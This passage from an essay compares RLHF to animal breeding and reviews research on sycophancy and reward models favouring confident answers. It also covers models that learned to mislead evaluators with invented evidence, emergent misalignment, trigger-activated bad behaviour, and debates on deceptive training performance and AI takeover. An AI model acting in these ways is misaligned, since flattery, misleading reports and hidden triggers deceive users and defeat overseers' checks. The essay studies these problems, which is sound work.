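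Pointers are a closer comparison, because people bred them to give a signal. A pointer's stance affects the hunter but doesn't move the hidden bird. The hunter then walks forward and sees whether a bird flies up. Hunters had reason to breed from the dogs that were usually right, so pointing has the function of showing where birds are, although it works only through a person.

| Case | What the behaviour acts on | What decides whether it succeeds |
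|---|---|---|
| A frog snaps at a fly | The fly | Whether the frog gets food |
| A collie herds | The sheep | Whether the sheep go where the shepherd wants |
| A pointer points | The hunter | Whether the hunter finds a bird there |
| A model answers a question | The rater | Whether the rater prefers the answer, with or without checking it |

The model's case resembles the pointer's only if something plays the role that the bird plays for the hunter. When a hunter walks towards a bush or a monkey runs up a tree in response to a signal, the action turns out well or badly depending on whether the signal was right. A rater who prefers one answer to another usually does nothing further with it, and gets the same pay whether or not the answer is true.

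Raters can make up for this by checking answers before they choose. A rater who looks up each claim in a reliable source is likely to catch a false answer, like a hunter who walks to the bush to see whether there is a bird. A rater who relies on memory is more like a hunter who stays on the path and approves of a dog for pointing at places where there were birds last year. The facts still influence that hunter's choices, but only through what he learned earlier, so he would give no credit to a dog that found a bird somewhere new. A rater who goes by an answer's confident tone is like someone who judges pointers by their posture on an empty lawn. If dogs were bred that way, the function of their posture would be to look good to judges, and pointing where there was no bird would not be a failure.

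One model's training can include all these ways of rating. Its disposition to give correct dates might have the function of stating the truth, because raters looked the dates up, while its disposition to explain historical causes might have only the function of sounding right to them. On the selected-effects theory each disposition has its own history, but the charge that a model borrows its functions from the raters and the reply to that charge both treat the model as a single case.

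Some training also rewards outputs for their effects on something other than a rater. When a program runs a model's code and rewards it for passing tests, the code has to work on a real computer, just as a collie has to move real sheep. User feedback can have a similar effect if users try the advice before rating it. If someone follows a model's instructions for repairing a tap and marks them down because the tap still drips, the result of the repair influences the model's later answers.

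## Whether function follows what raters wanted or what won their approval

Raters usually want correct answers, but they can reward only answers that seem correct to them. They are like the breeders who wanted fast pigeons but bred from birds with long tails. If a trained disposition gets its function from the purpose behind the training, the function of a model's way of answering questions is to give correct answers, even when raters rewarded it for something else. On the selected-effects theory, its function is to win approval, and giving correct answers is part of that function only to the extent that correctness helped win approval.

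Saying that a disposition's function is to win approval is not very informative by itself, because every disposition that raters reward has that function. When we say what a tool is for, we name what Griffiths calls a "penultimate level capacity", the capacity that leads people to make more of the tool. In RLHF, we likewise need to know which feature of an answer led raters to approve it. It may have been the answer's correctness, its confident tone, its agreement with the user, or several of these together.

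### A hundred comparisons

Suppose a model writes two answers to each of 100 history questions, one definite and one vague, and the rater always chooses the definite one. In 70 cases, the rater looks up the facts and chooses the definite answer because it is correct. In the other 30, the definite answer is wrong, but the rater has no time to check and chooses it because it sounds confident. Training on these choices makes the model more likely to give definite answers.

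The rater wanted correct answers in all 100 cases, so on the purpose view the function of the habit of giving definite answers is to be correct. On the selected-effects theory the habit has two functions, because being correct and sounding confident each won some of the comparisons. The table shows how this changes with the share of comparisons each won.

| Won by being correct | Won by sounding confident | Function on the purpose view | Function on the selected-effects theory | Is a convincing wrong answer a failure on the selected-effects theory? |
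|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Being correct | Being correct | Yes |
| 70 | 30 | Being correct | Both, but mainly being correct | It fails at one function and performs the other |
| 30 | 70 | Being correct | Both, but mainly sounding confident | It fails at one function and performs the other |
| 0 | 100 | Being correct | Sounding confident | No |

A 50 percent share of the selection is not a threshold for having a function. If any amount of selection confers a function, the habit has both functions even when selection is split 99 to 1 between them. If functions instead come in degrees, that split makes sounding confident barely a function of the habit.

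The record of choices doesn't show which row of the table applies. A rater who never looked anything up and always picked the more confident answer would have made the same 100 choices, and 70 of the chosen answers would still have been correct. But their correctness would not have influenced the rater, just as the colour of the balls did not influence how far they fell in Sober's toy. The habit would then have the function of sounding confident rather than being correct.

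### Varying accuracy and appearance separately

An experiment can distinguish raters who check facts from raters who go by tone. The experimenter shows raters the answer "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932" and the same sentence with the year changed to 1934, so tone, length and layout stay the same. If raters prefer the true version 90 times out of 100, accuracy is affecting their approval, and if they split evenly, it isn't. The experimenter can then keep the right year and make the sentence more hesitant, to see how much tone matters.

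Varying both accuracy and confidence gives four kinds of answer. Suppose raters approve of 80 per cent of correct, confident answers, 76 per cent of wrong, confident ones, 45 per cent of correct, hesitant ones, and 41 per cent of wrong, hesitant ones. Being correct then raises the approval rate by 4 percentage points, and sounding confident raises it by 35. The function of a habit trained by these raters would mainly be to sound confident.

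Accuracy can affect approval only through something the rater notices, such as an encyclopedia entry, so the experimenter should not hold fixed everything a rater could notice, and should give raters the same time, sources and instructions that the raters who shaped the model had. If a reward model supplied the scores during training, the experimenter has to test the reward model too.

A defender of the purpose view can accept any result of this experiment and still say that the habit is for being correct, just as an amulet is for protection even though it never protects anyone. But the experiment can find cases where the two views imply different functions.

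Several studies have used parts of this design. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) combined correct and incorrect chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine with high and low stated confidence. Participants judged the answers before and after learning which were correct. They rated correct answers only slightly higher than incorrect ones (3.45 and 3.38 on average) for containing the information needed to judge their accuracy.

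Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. Since the instruction could also change how many errors the models made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers overlooked factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. This correlation alone doesn't show that assertiveness raised the quality ratings, because good answers may come across as more assertive.

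Reward models can respond to appearance differently from raters. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to make answers longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more like a list, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The automated judges' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4 per cent of cases. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences and at +0.36 with a strong reward model's.

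A slight imbalance in the training data may be the cause. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the people who supplied the data chose the one with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time. If a model learns to use jargon from such a reward model, the function of that habit is to earn a high score, even though the people in the experiment didn't like the jargon.

### What preference data favour

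*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that raters reward agreement. Sycophancy is the tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistake. The researchers found it in all five AI assistants they tested. When they asked "Are you sure?" about its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

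To see whether human feedback had encouraged this, they examined 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. A statistical model estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred if the others stayed the same. The largest effects were about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was among the most important features, but being truthful also helped. If the estimates are right, these data resemble the middle rows of the table, where a habit has two functions. However, like a breeder's selection gradient, the method covers only measured features, and GPT-4 may have mislabelled some answers as truthful.

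Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each one, compared a persuasive answer that endorsed it with a bare correction and with a correction that explained the mistake. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but for the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Both corrections were true, so the explanation must account for the difference in their scores, though an explanation is useful as well as impressive.

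Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. When they preferred a false answer, it must have convinced them or matched what they already believed. Agreement could not have flattered them, because the users, not the crowdworkers, had stated the misconceptions.

Later work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than this history implies and varies between groups. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often right. They used a language model to grade how much answers in three datasets agreed with users' claims. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

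| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, so rewarding agreement in those cases also rewards accuracy. But visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured agreeing with invalid moral claims, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreeing with them. Two models could therefore acquire the same habit of agreeing but with different functions, because their developers collected feedback from different people in different ways.

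Reward models can favour agreement with a user on particular questions even if raters don't favour it overall. For each question in its experiment, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* compared 64 answers that endorsed a user's false belief with 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. As the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger batches, sycophancy became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

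Agreement is only one of many features that affect raters' choices. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven datasets for such features without choosing them beforehand. In HH-RLHF, an answer that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question was 14 percentage points less likely to win. On Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer was 8 points more likely to win, and in Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type added 19 points. These figures can't show whether raters prefer confidence to accuracy, because the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers.

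Movva and colleagues point out that raters can express a preference for a feature only if the answers they compare differ in it, so accuracy can't decide between two equally accurate answers. They add that a feature that merely accompanies the winning answers, as tidy headings might, can still influence a model trained on them.

Some preference data are consistent with a gap between what raters wanted and what won their approval. *UNMASK* (2026) analysed RewardBench 2, a collection of preferences for testing reward models. In the mathematics section, a didactic opening predicted the preferred answer better than correctness did, and in the factual section, the preference depended on headings.

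People can also prefer advice that doesn't help them to be right. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants evaluated claims with the help of AI advice in several rhetorical styles. They liked a style called Alternative Framing best, though it didn't reliably improve their accuracy. A style called Oracle improved accuracy the most but ranked in the middle for preference.

### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

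Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured approval and correctness separately. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote computer programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to look for faults. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments, so they had a reason to care about accuracy.

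After RLHF, evaluators approved of the model's work more often, although the work was barely more likely to be correct. They also accepted more of its wrong answers.

| Task | Source of reward in training | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
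| Questions | Reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model defended wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the selected-effects theory, these behaviors seem similar to the pigeon's tail, because both spread by winning a judge's approval.

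But the study's design exaggerated the problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task were never given the story. The language model was given so little of it that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the gain. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

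The results of Wen and colleagues are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The two studies are still useful to compare, because both aimed at correct answers. A reward model without access to the story can only score an argument by how it sounds, like a breeder who judges birds by their tails and never times their flights. In the corrected version, correct answers could earn a reward, and the model learned to give them more often.

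### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April, although users had liked it in tests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from rewarding thumbs-ups.

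OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, so if the company's purpose determines the function, the flattery was a malfunction. On the selected-effects theory, to the extent that thumbs-ups rewarded the flattery, it had the function of pleasing users and performed it well. Most of the users who gave them probably had no plan and favoured what they liked, as Darwin's keeper of pointers did.

Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it responded positively, and OpenAI released it. If those users liked this version partly for its flattery, the flattery helped to get the version released as well as to earn rewards for individual answers.

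### What better measurement changes

Pigeon breeders can race their birds instead of judging them by their tails. Developers can likewise improve how they judge answers by giving raters more time and better sources, telling them to put accuracy before style, hiring experts, and revising a model when they discover a fault. Raters will then more often approve answers because they are correct, and the two views will more often imply the same function.

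The two views still describe the improvement differently. On the purpose view, the model's habit always had the function of being correct and now performs it better. On the selected-effects theory, better checking gives the habit that function, which it previously lacked or had only to a small degree.

Experiments support the idea that better checking helps. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for true correctness, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Sharma and colleagues had a model write 4,096 answers about each misconception and used a judge to pick the best. When the judge was Claude 2's reward model, about 75 per cent of the answers picked for the hardest cases were sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, the figure was about 25 per cent, apparently because the model sometimes wrote no truthful answer. Bharadwaj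 and colleagues retrained reward models on examples in which the showier answer lost, and the models' rate of disagreement with human judgements fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

Instructions alone may not get raters to judge only what they are asked to judge. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to judge factual errors regardless of what the request said, but they still reported more errors when an answer had been written for a different request. This suggests that a poor overall impression affected their judgement of the facts. When other crowdworkers gave a single score for quality, factual errors lowered the score much less than a refusal to answer did.

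Correcting one fault in a reward model can make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that if developers stop a reward model from favouring long answers, training may instead push harder towards sycophancy and expressed confidence, because these also tend to accompany good answers. Similarly, a breeder who wants fast pigeons might stop judging them by their tails and start judging them by their wings, still without timing their flights.

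Training a model on clearly stated good aims can still reward the wrong effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using automated judges whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and values picked at random produced changes in both directions.

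Developers who revise a model can change the function of an existing habit. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block any release that behaved badly, even if users liked it. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also announced changes to training. Suppose a habit of giving definite answers first spread because it sounded confident, and experts later keep rewarding it only when the answers are correct. Griffiths defines function by recent selection, so the habit's function can change from sounding confident to being correct, much as the function of the basset's ears may have changed.

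## What the breeding comparison predicts about trained models outside training

People use models in situations that never came up in training, and knowing which answers earned rewards doesn't tell us how a model will behave there. Writers on the risks of powerful AI have argued for years about how models will behave in such situations, at first by comparing training with natural selection and later by comparing it with breeding. They seldom mention proper functions, and mainly want to know what a model will try to do when it can do far more than it could in training.

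### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI built by anything like current methods would kill everyone. One of their main reasons is a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them a liking for sugar and sex, which used to lead to descendants, rather than an overriding wish for descendants. People now eat ice cream and use contraception, satisfying those desires without the effect that made them common.

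Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's weights step by step to improve its score. They think it will leave a model with preferences that worked well in training but that nobody could have predicted. The function of a liking for sweet things is to get energy, but people want sweetness. When somebody stirs an artificial sweetener into coffee, the desire is satisfied without performing its function.

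In a defence of the book, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, quotes an argument from its online resources that doesn't mention evolution. Suppose developers train an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to care about red barns, or it might come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. Any of these preferences would lead it to paint this barn, but each would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Even if we know the red barn earned the reward, we still don't know which preference led the AI to paint it.

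Critics of the comparison with evolution point out that natural selection is much less precise than gradient descent. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, notes that everything animals learn is lost when they die, and that selection only slightly changes the balance of traits in the next generation. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, add that natural selection can alter only the genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network. They think human learning is a closer parallel. For example, if everyone around a child condemns lending money at interest, the child will probably grow up to condemn it too.

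This criticism also counts against comparing training with breeding, because breeders work through the genome too. But breeders choose what to select for, as other critics of Yudkowsky have stressed.

### Breeding people to be friendly

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* in reply to Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. Christiano calls natural selection a "relatively weak analogy" for training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately, and thinks animal breeding is a better one. If people bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), he thinks the humans they bred would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour.

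Christiano adds that the breeding could plausibly break down even if the smartest of the friendly humans ran it continuously and carefully, though at a level very far beyond current human abilities. This conclusion is more tentative than Yudkowsky's, and Christiano gives little argument for it. He also agrees, at the start of the same post, that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control away from humanity.

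Nobody has bred humans for friendliness, so the evidence has to come from other species, such as the tame foxes. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* raises two doubts about applying that evidence to humans. One is that people in the breeding programme might learn to game the test of friendliness. The programme would then favour people who seemed friendly to the testers, much as pigeon breeders favoured birds that looked fast. Unlike the pigeons, these people could work out what the testers wanted and plan accordingly.

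The other doubt is that friendly humans already exist, whereas nobody has yet seen an aligned superhuman AI. A breeder of humans could start with the friendliest people alive. This is a fair point about where the programme starts, but it doesn't show that breeding can't go further. Modern broilers grow faster than any chicken did before people began breeding birds for meat. Breeders still can't check a trait in an animal that doesn't exist yet, and Christiano's own limit concerns cases of that kind.

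### Tigers and bulldogs

After the book came out, the blogger Zack M. Davis asked on the forum LessWrong how MIRI answered Christiano. He pointed out that a whole chapter of the book depends on the comparison with evolution, and that Yudkowsky had praised Christiano's post as a solid contribution. Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, replied but stressed that he was giving his own view.

Sabien's main example is the tiger, which is bright orange though it hunts by stealth in green undergrowth. Its prey can hardly tell orange from green, so natural selection did not remove the orange. Sabien concludes that selection controls only the features that affect who gets selected, and that other features can vary freely. Developers likewise shape a model only in the respects they know to test. He thinks breeders have an easier task because they begin with a dog, whose traits they know and which varies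 in fairly predictable ways. A model could pass the same tests while being far stranger inside than a dog.

Another participant noticed that the tiger can support the opposite conclusion. Selection completely succeeded in hiding tigers from their prey, even though their fur is orange. By analogy, developers would get what they select for, along with oddities that don't matter to them. The tiger supports Sabien only if some features that developers fail to test later turn out to be important. That is quite possible, but the example doesn't show it.

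Sabien later added the examples of bulldogs and pugs. Breeders began with an animal they knew well and had a clear aim, yet they couldn't get the faces they wanted without breathing problems. This failure differs from the tiger's because the problem was easy to notice. Anyone can hear a pug wheeze, but the wheezing comes with the flat face breeders want. Developers could face both kinds of failure. They might miss a bad disposition altogether, or see it clearly and find that it comes with one they want.

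Davis objected to a different step, Sabien's argument that developers shouldn't expect to get the model they had in mind because a vast number of possible models would pass any given set of tests. Davis replied that training doesn't pick among those models at random, so their number alone isn't enough to establish Sabien's conclusion. There is evidence that gradient descent favours simple solutions, and separate training runs often end up with similar ones. Developers can also give a model billions of examples of the behaviour they want, which no dog breeder can do, a difference Davis illustrated by asking readers to imagine breeding a dog to speak perfect English.

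One of Sabien's colleagues answered that the simplest solution that fits the examples might still not be what the developers intended. Davis agreed that this was possible and said he had never claimed alignment was easy. By this point they were no longer arguing about breeding. They disagreed about generalisation, which is how a model that has learned from some examples behaves in cases unlike them, and we can't learn much about that from dogs or tigers.

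### A more precise tool than breeding

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, defends the comparison with breeding at greater length. Breeders choose the surroundings their animals must do well in, just as developers choose a model's training text and the tasks that earn rewards. Dogs therefore became good at living with people, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. On this view, it is more useful to ask how well dogs turned out by their breeders' standards than to object, as critics do, that humans don't try to maximise their descendants.

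The post then argues that gradient descent is better than breeding because it doesn't need useful variation to arise first, and because it can give a model complex concepts that a genome could hardly encode. For example, a language model can produce a fairly detailed explanation of what people want from a companion, but nothing in a dog's genes amounts to that idea.

The post concedes that understanding what developers want is not the same as wanting it. It also doubts that superintelligent dogs would be safe, since they might replace humanity with owners who never tired of throwing sticks. This should worry anyone reassured by friendly dogs, because a dog's affection has never been tested by a choice between its owner and an improved version of that owner.

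The post's claim that developers have complete control over what they reward is true only of the rule that assigns the scores. A breeder who judges pigeons by their tails has the same control over which birds to keep. In the GPT-4o update, OpenAI decided to reward thumbs-ups, but it didn't decide that flattery would earn them.

A further complication is that training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves almost everywhere. The post describes this as a possible difference between gradient descent and human learning.

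### When narrow training has broad effects

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to write unsafe computer code and began to give malicious answers on subjects unrelated to code. The paper calls this effect emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the original experiment and newer ones.

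The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help and the reply was only code with a security flaw, with no warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a chosen set of ordinary questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. The rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1.

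This looks like a correlated response, such as the white spots that may have come with tameness in foxes. Here the researchers trained for flawed code and got bad advice about marriage as well. But they needed to find out whether the flawed code itself was responsible, so they ran three comparisons:

- They trained a model in much the same way on secure code.
- They trained a model on the same insecure code, but with users who had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.
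- They trained a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

None of these models became similarly misaligned. The second comparison is the most informative, because the code was the same and only the request differed. The researchers therefore hypothesize that the effect depends on the intention the examples seem to show. Code that secretly endangers a user suggests a malicious assistant, and a model that learns to produce it may learn to respond like such an assistant in general. They say much about the effect remains unexplained.

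Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, looked inside the model for the reason. They could train a model to behave badly on the narrow task alone, but only by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, the measure of drift that developers also use in RLHF. Without the penalty, training led to general misalignment, which fitted the examples and survived disturbance better than the narrow kind. It is as if one common gene made hens both lay more eggs and become aggressive, while a rarer gene only increased laying. A breeder who selected only for egg count would mostly get the common gene.

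If fine-tuning counts as selection, this result affects which behaviours we should call by-products. Suppose a general tendency to act maliciously helped the model match the examples of insecure code. Training would then have favoured the tendency because of that effect, so its function would be to produce insecure code. The advice about hitmen did nothing to help the model match the examples, so it would be a by-product of the tendency, like the thumping of a heart.

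The comparison with breeding fails in at least two ways. A hen's chicks inherit the same genes whatever the keeper's reason for breeding from her. In the experiment, however, the training examples included the reason for the insecure code, and changing that reason removed the effect. Breeders can also predict a correlated response, whereas Betley and colleagues found theirs unexpectedly.

The misalignment also varied with the form of the question, whereas a fox's white patch stays white wherever the fox goes. The models gave more misaligned answers when Betley and colleagues asked for answers laid out like code, which resembled the training examples. Finally, the models in this experiment learned by imitating examples, not from scores on their own answers. Other researchers have since found emergent misalignment in models that learned to exploit loopholes in how their work was scored, which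 is closer to what could go wrong in RLHF.

### Function, goal and future behaviour

Arguments from breeding often run together three claims about a model. Take a model that usually admits its mistakes because raters rewarded it for doing so:

1. Its disposition to admit mistakes has the function of correcting users' false beliefs.
2. The model has the goal of correcting users' false beliefs.
3. The model will go on admitting mistakes in conditions unlike its training.

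The claim about function is about the past. On the selected-effects theory, it is true if raters rewarded admissions of error because those admissions corrected false beliefs, whatever the model is like now. The other two claims could still be false.

Bred animals show that a trait can have a function without the animal having a matching goal. An everlasting layer's lack of broodiness has the function of increasing egg laying, but the trait is just the absence of an urge, and a hen can have it without wanting more eggs. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* gives an example from the wild, a moth whose wing pattern deceives predators without the moth knowing what it is doing.

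Even if models, being cleverer than moths, perform well by having goals, their performance in training doesn't show which goals they have. Lawfare quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that a mind "being trained to succeed" is "being trained to want". This may be right about capable models, but many different goals could produce the same rewarded behaviour, as the barn painter shows. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that rewarding a model doesn't generally make it want reward. He adds that a sufficiently capable model with almost any goal might perform well in training, because doing so would keep its influence over the world. A model could then admit its mistakes for reasons that have nothing to do with users' beliefs, and its admissions would still have the same function.

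Boudry draws a more reassuring conclusion from the moth. Its genes spread only if the deception works, but a model that deceives a user after its release isn't copied more as a result. He infers that the word "deception" is misleading when applied to the model. However, developers sometimes train later versions on users' reactions, as OpenAI did with thumbs-ups. And the lack of a reproductive benefit doesn't show that the model has no goal. A man of ninety can plot to cheat his business partner even if doing so won't give him more descendants.

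A function doesn't guarantee that behaviour will persist in new conditions either. The clearest example from breeding is Muir's hens, whose restraint in group cages didn't carry over to contests between two birds. The function of that restraint didn't show that the hens were peaceful in general.

Betley and colleagues report a comparable case, in which some fine-tuned models behaved badly only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. A tester who never used the trigger would see nothing wrong. Whatever function the models' good answers had, it did not prevent the bad behavior when the trigger appeared.

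A behaviour may also persist while its useful effect disappears. People who use contraception still have sex, and a model may keep apologising to a program that can't be offended. So when someone predicts that a trained disposition will last, we should ask whether they mean the behaviour or the effect that was rewarded.

The evidence for each claim is different:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
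|---|---|
| The disposition has a certain function | Which effects of past answers caused them to earn rewards |
| The model has a matching goal | What the model does when its usual behaviour would no longer achieve that goal, and what inside the model produces the behaviour |
| The behaviour will persist | Tests in conditions like the new ones, or a well-tested theory of how training generalises |

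Training history can still help with predictions. If raters rewarded a model for admitting mistakes to many kinds of people on many subjects, it is more likely to admit them to someone new. This prediction rests on the variety of the training rather than on the function of the admissions, since another model's admissions could have the same function even if its raters had asked only about chemistry.

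Some conditions are also hard to reproduce in a test. A breeder can take a dog to a farm or a playground to see how it behaves, but nobody can find out how a person would act as an all-powerful emperor by staging the situation, because the person would know it was staged. Developers face the same difficulty with a model that is clever enough to recognise a test, since its behaviour in tests is then weaker evidence of what it would do with real power. Christiano's bred humans would pose this problem too, long before their abilities far exceeded those of present humans.

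Selection may also continue after people stop directing it. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that evolving AI systems needn't become selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures they face. Farmers largely control those pressures on a farm, but animals that escape must feed and breed without a farmer. The NESS (2026), a science blog, describes a warning that if AI systems vary and compete with no outside control, selection would favour whatever gets a system copied, including cheating and manipulation. If that happened, a disposition that raters had rewarded for honesty would last only if it also helped the system spread. On the selected-effects theory, its function could then change, just as broodiness would regain its old function in a flock of hens that had to hatch their own eggs.
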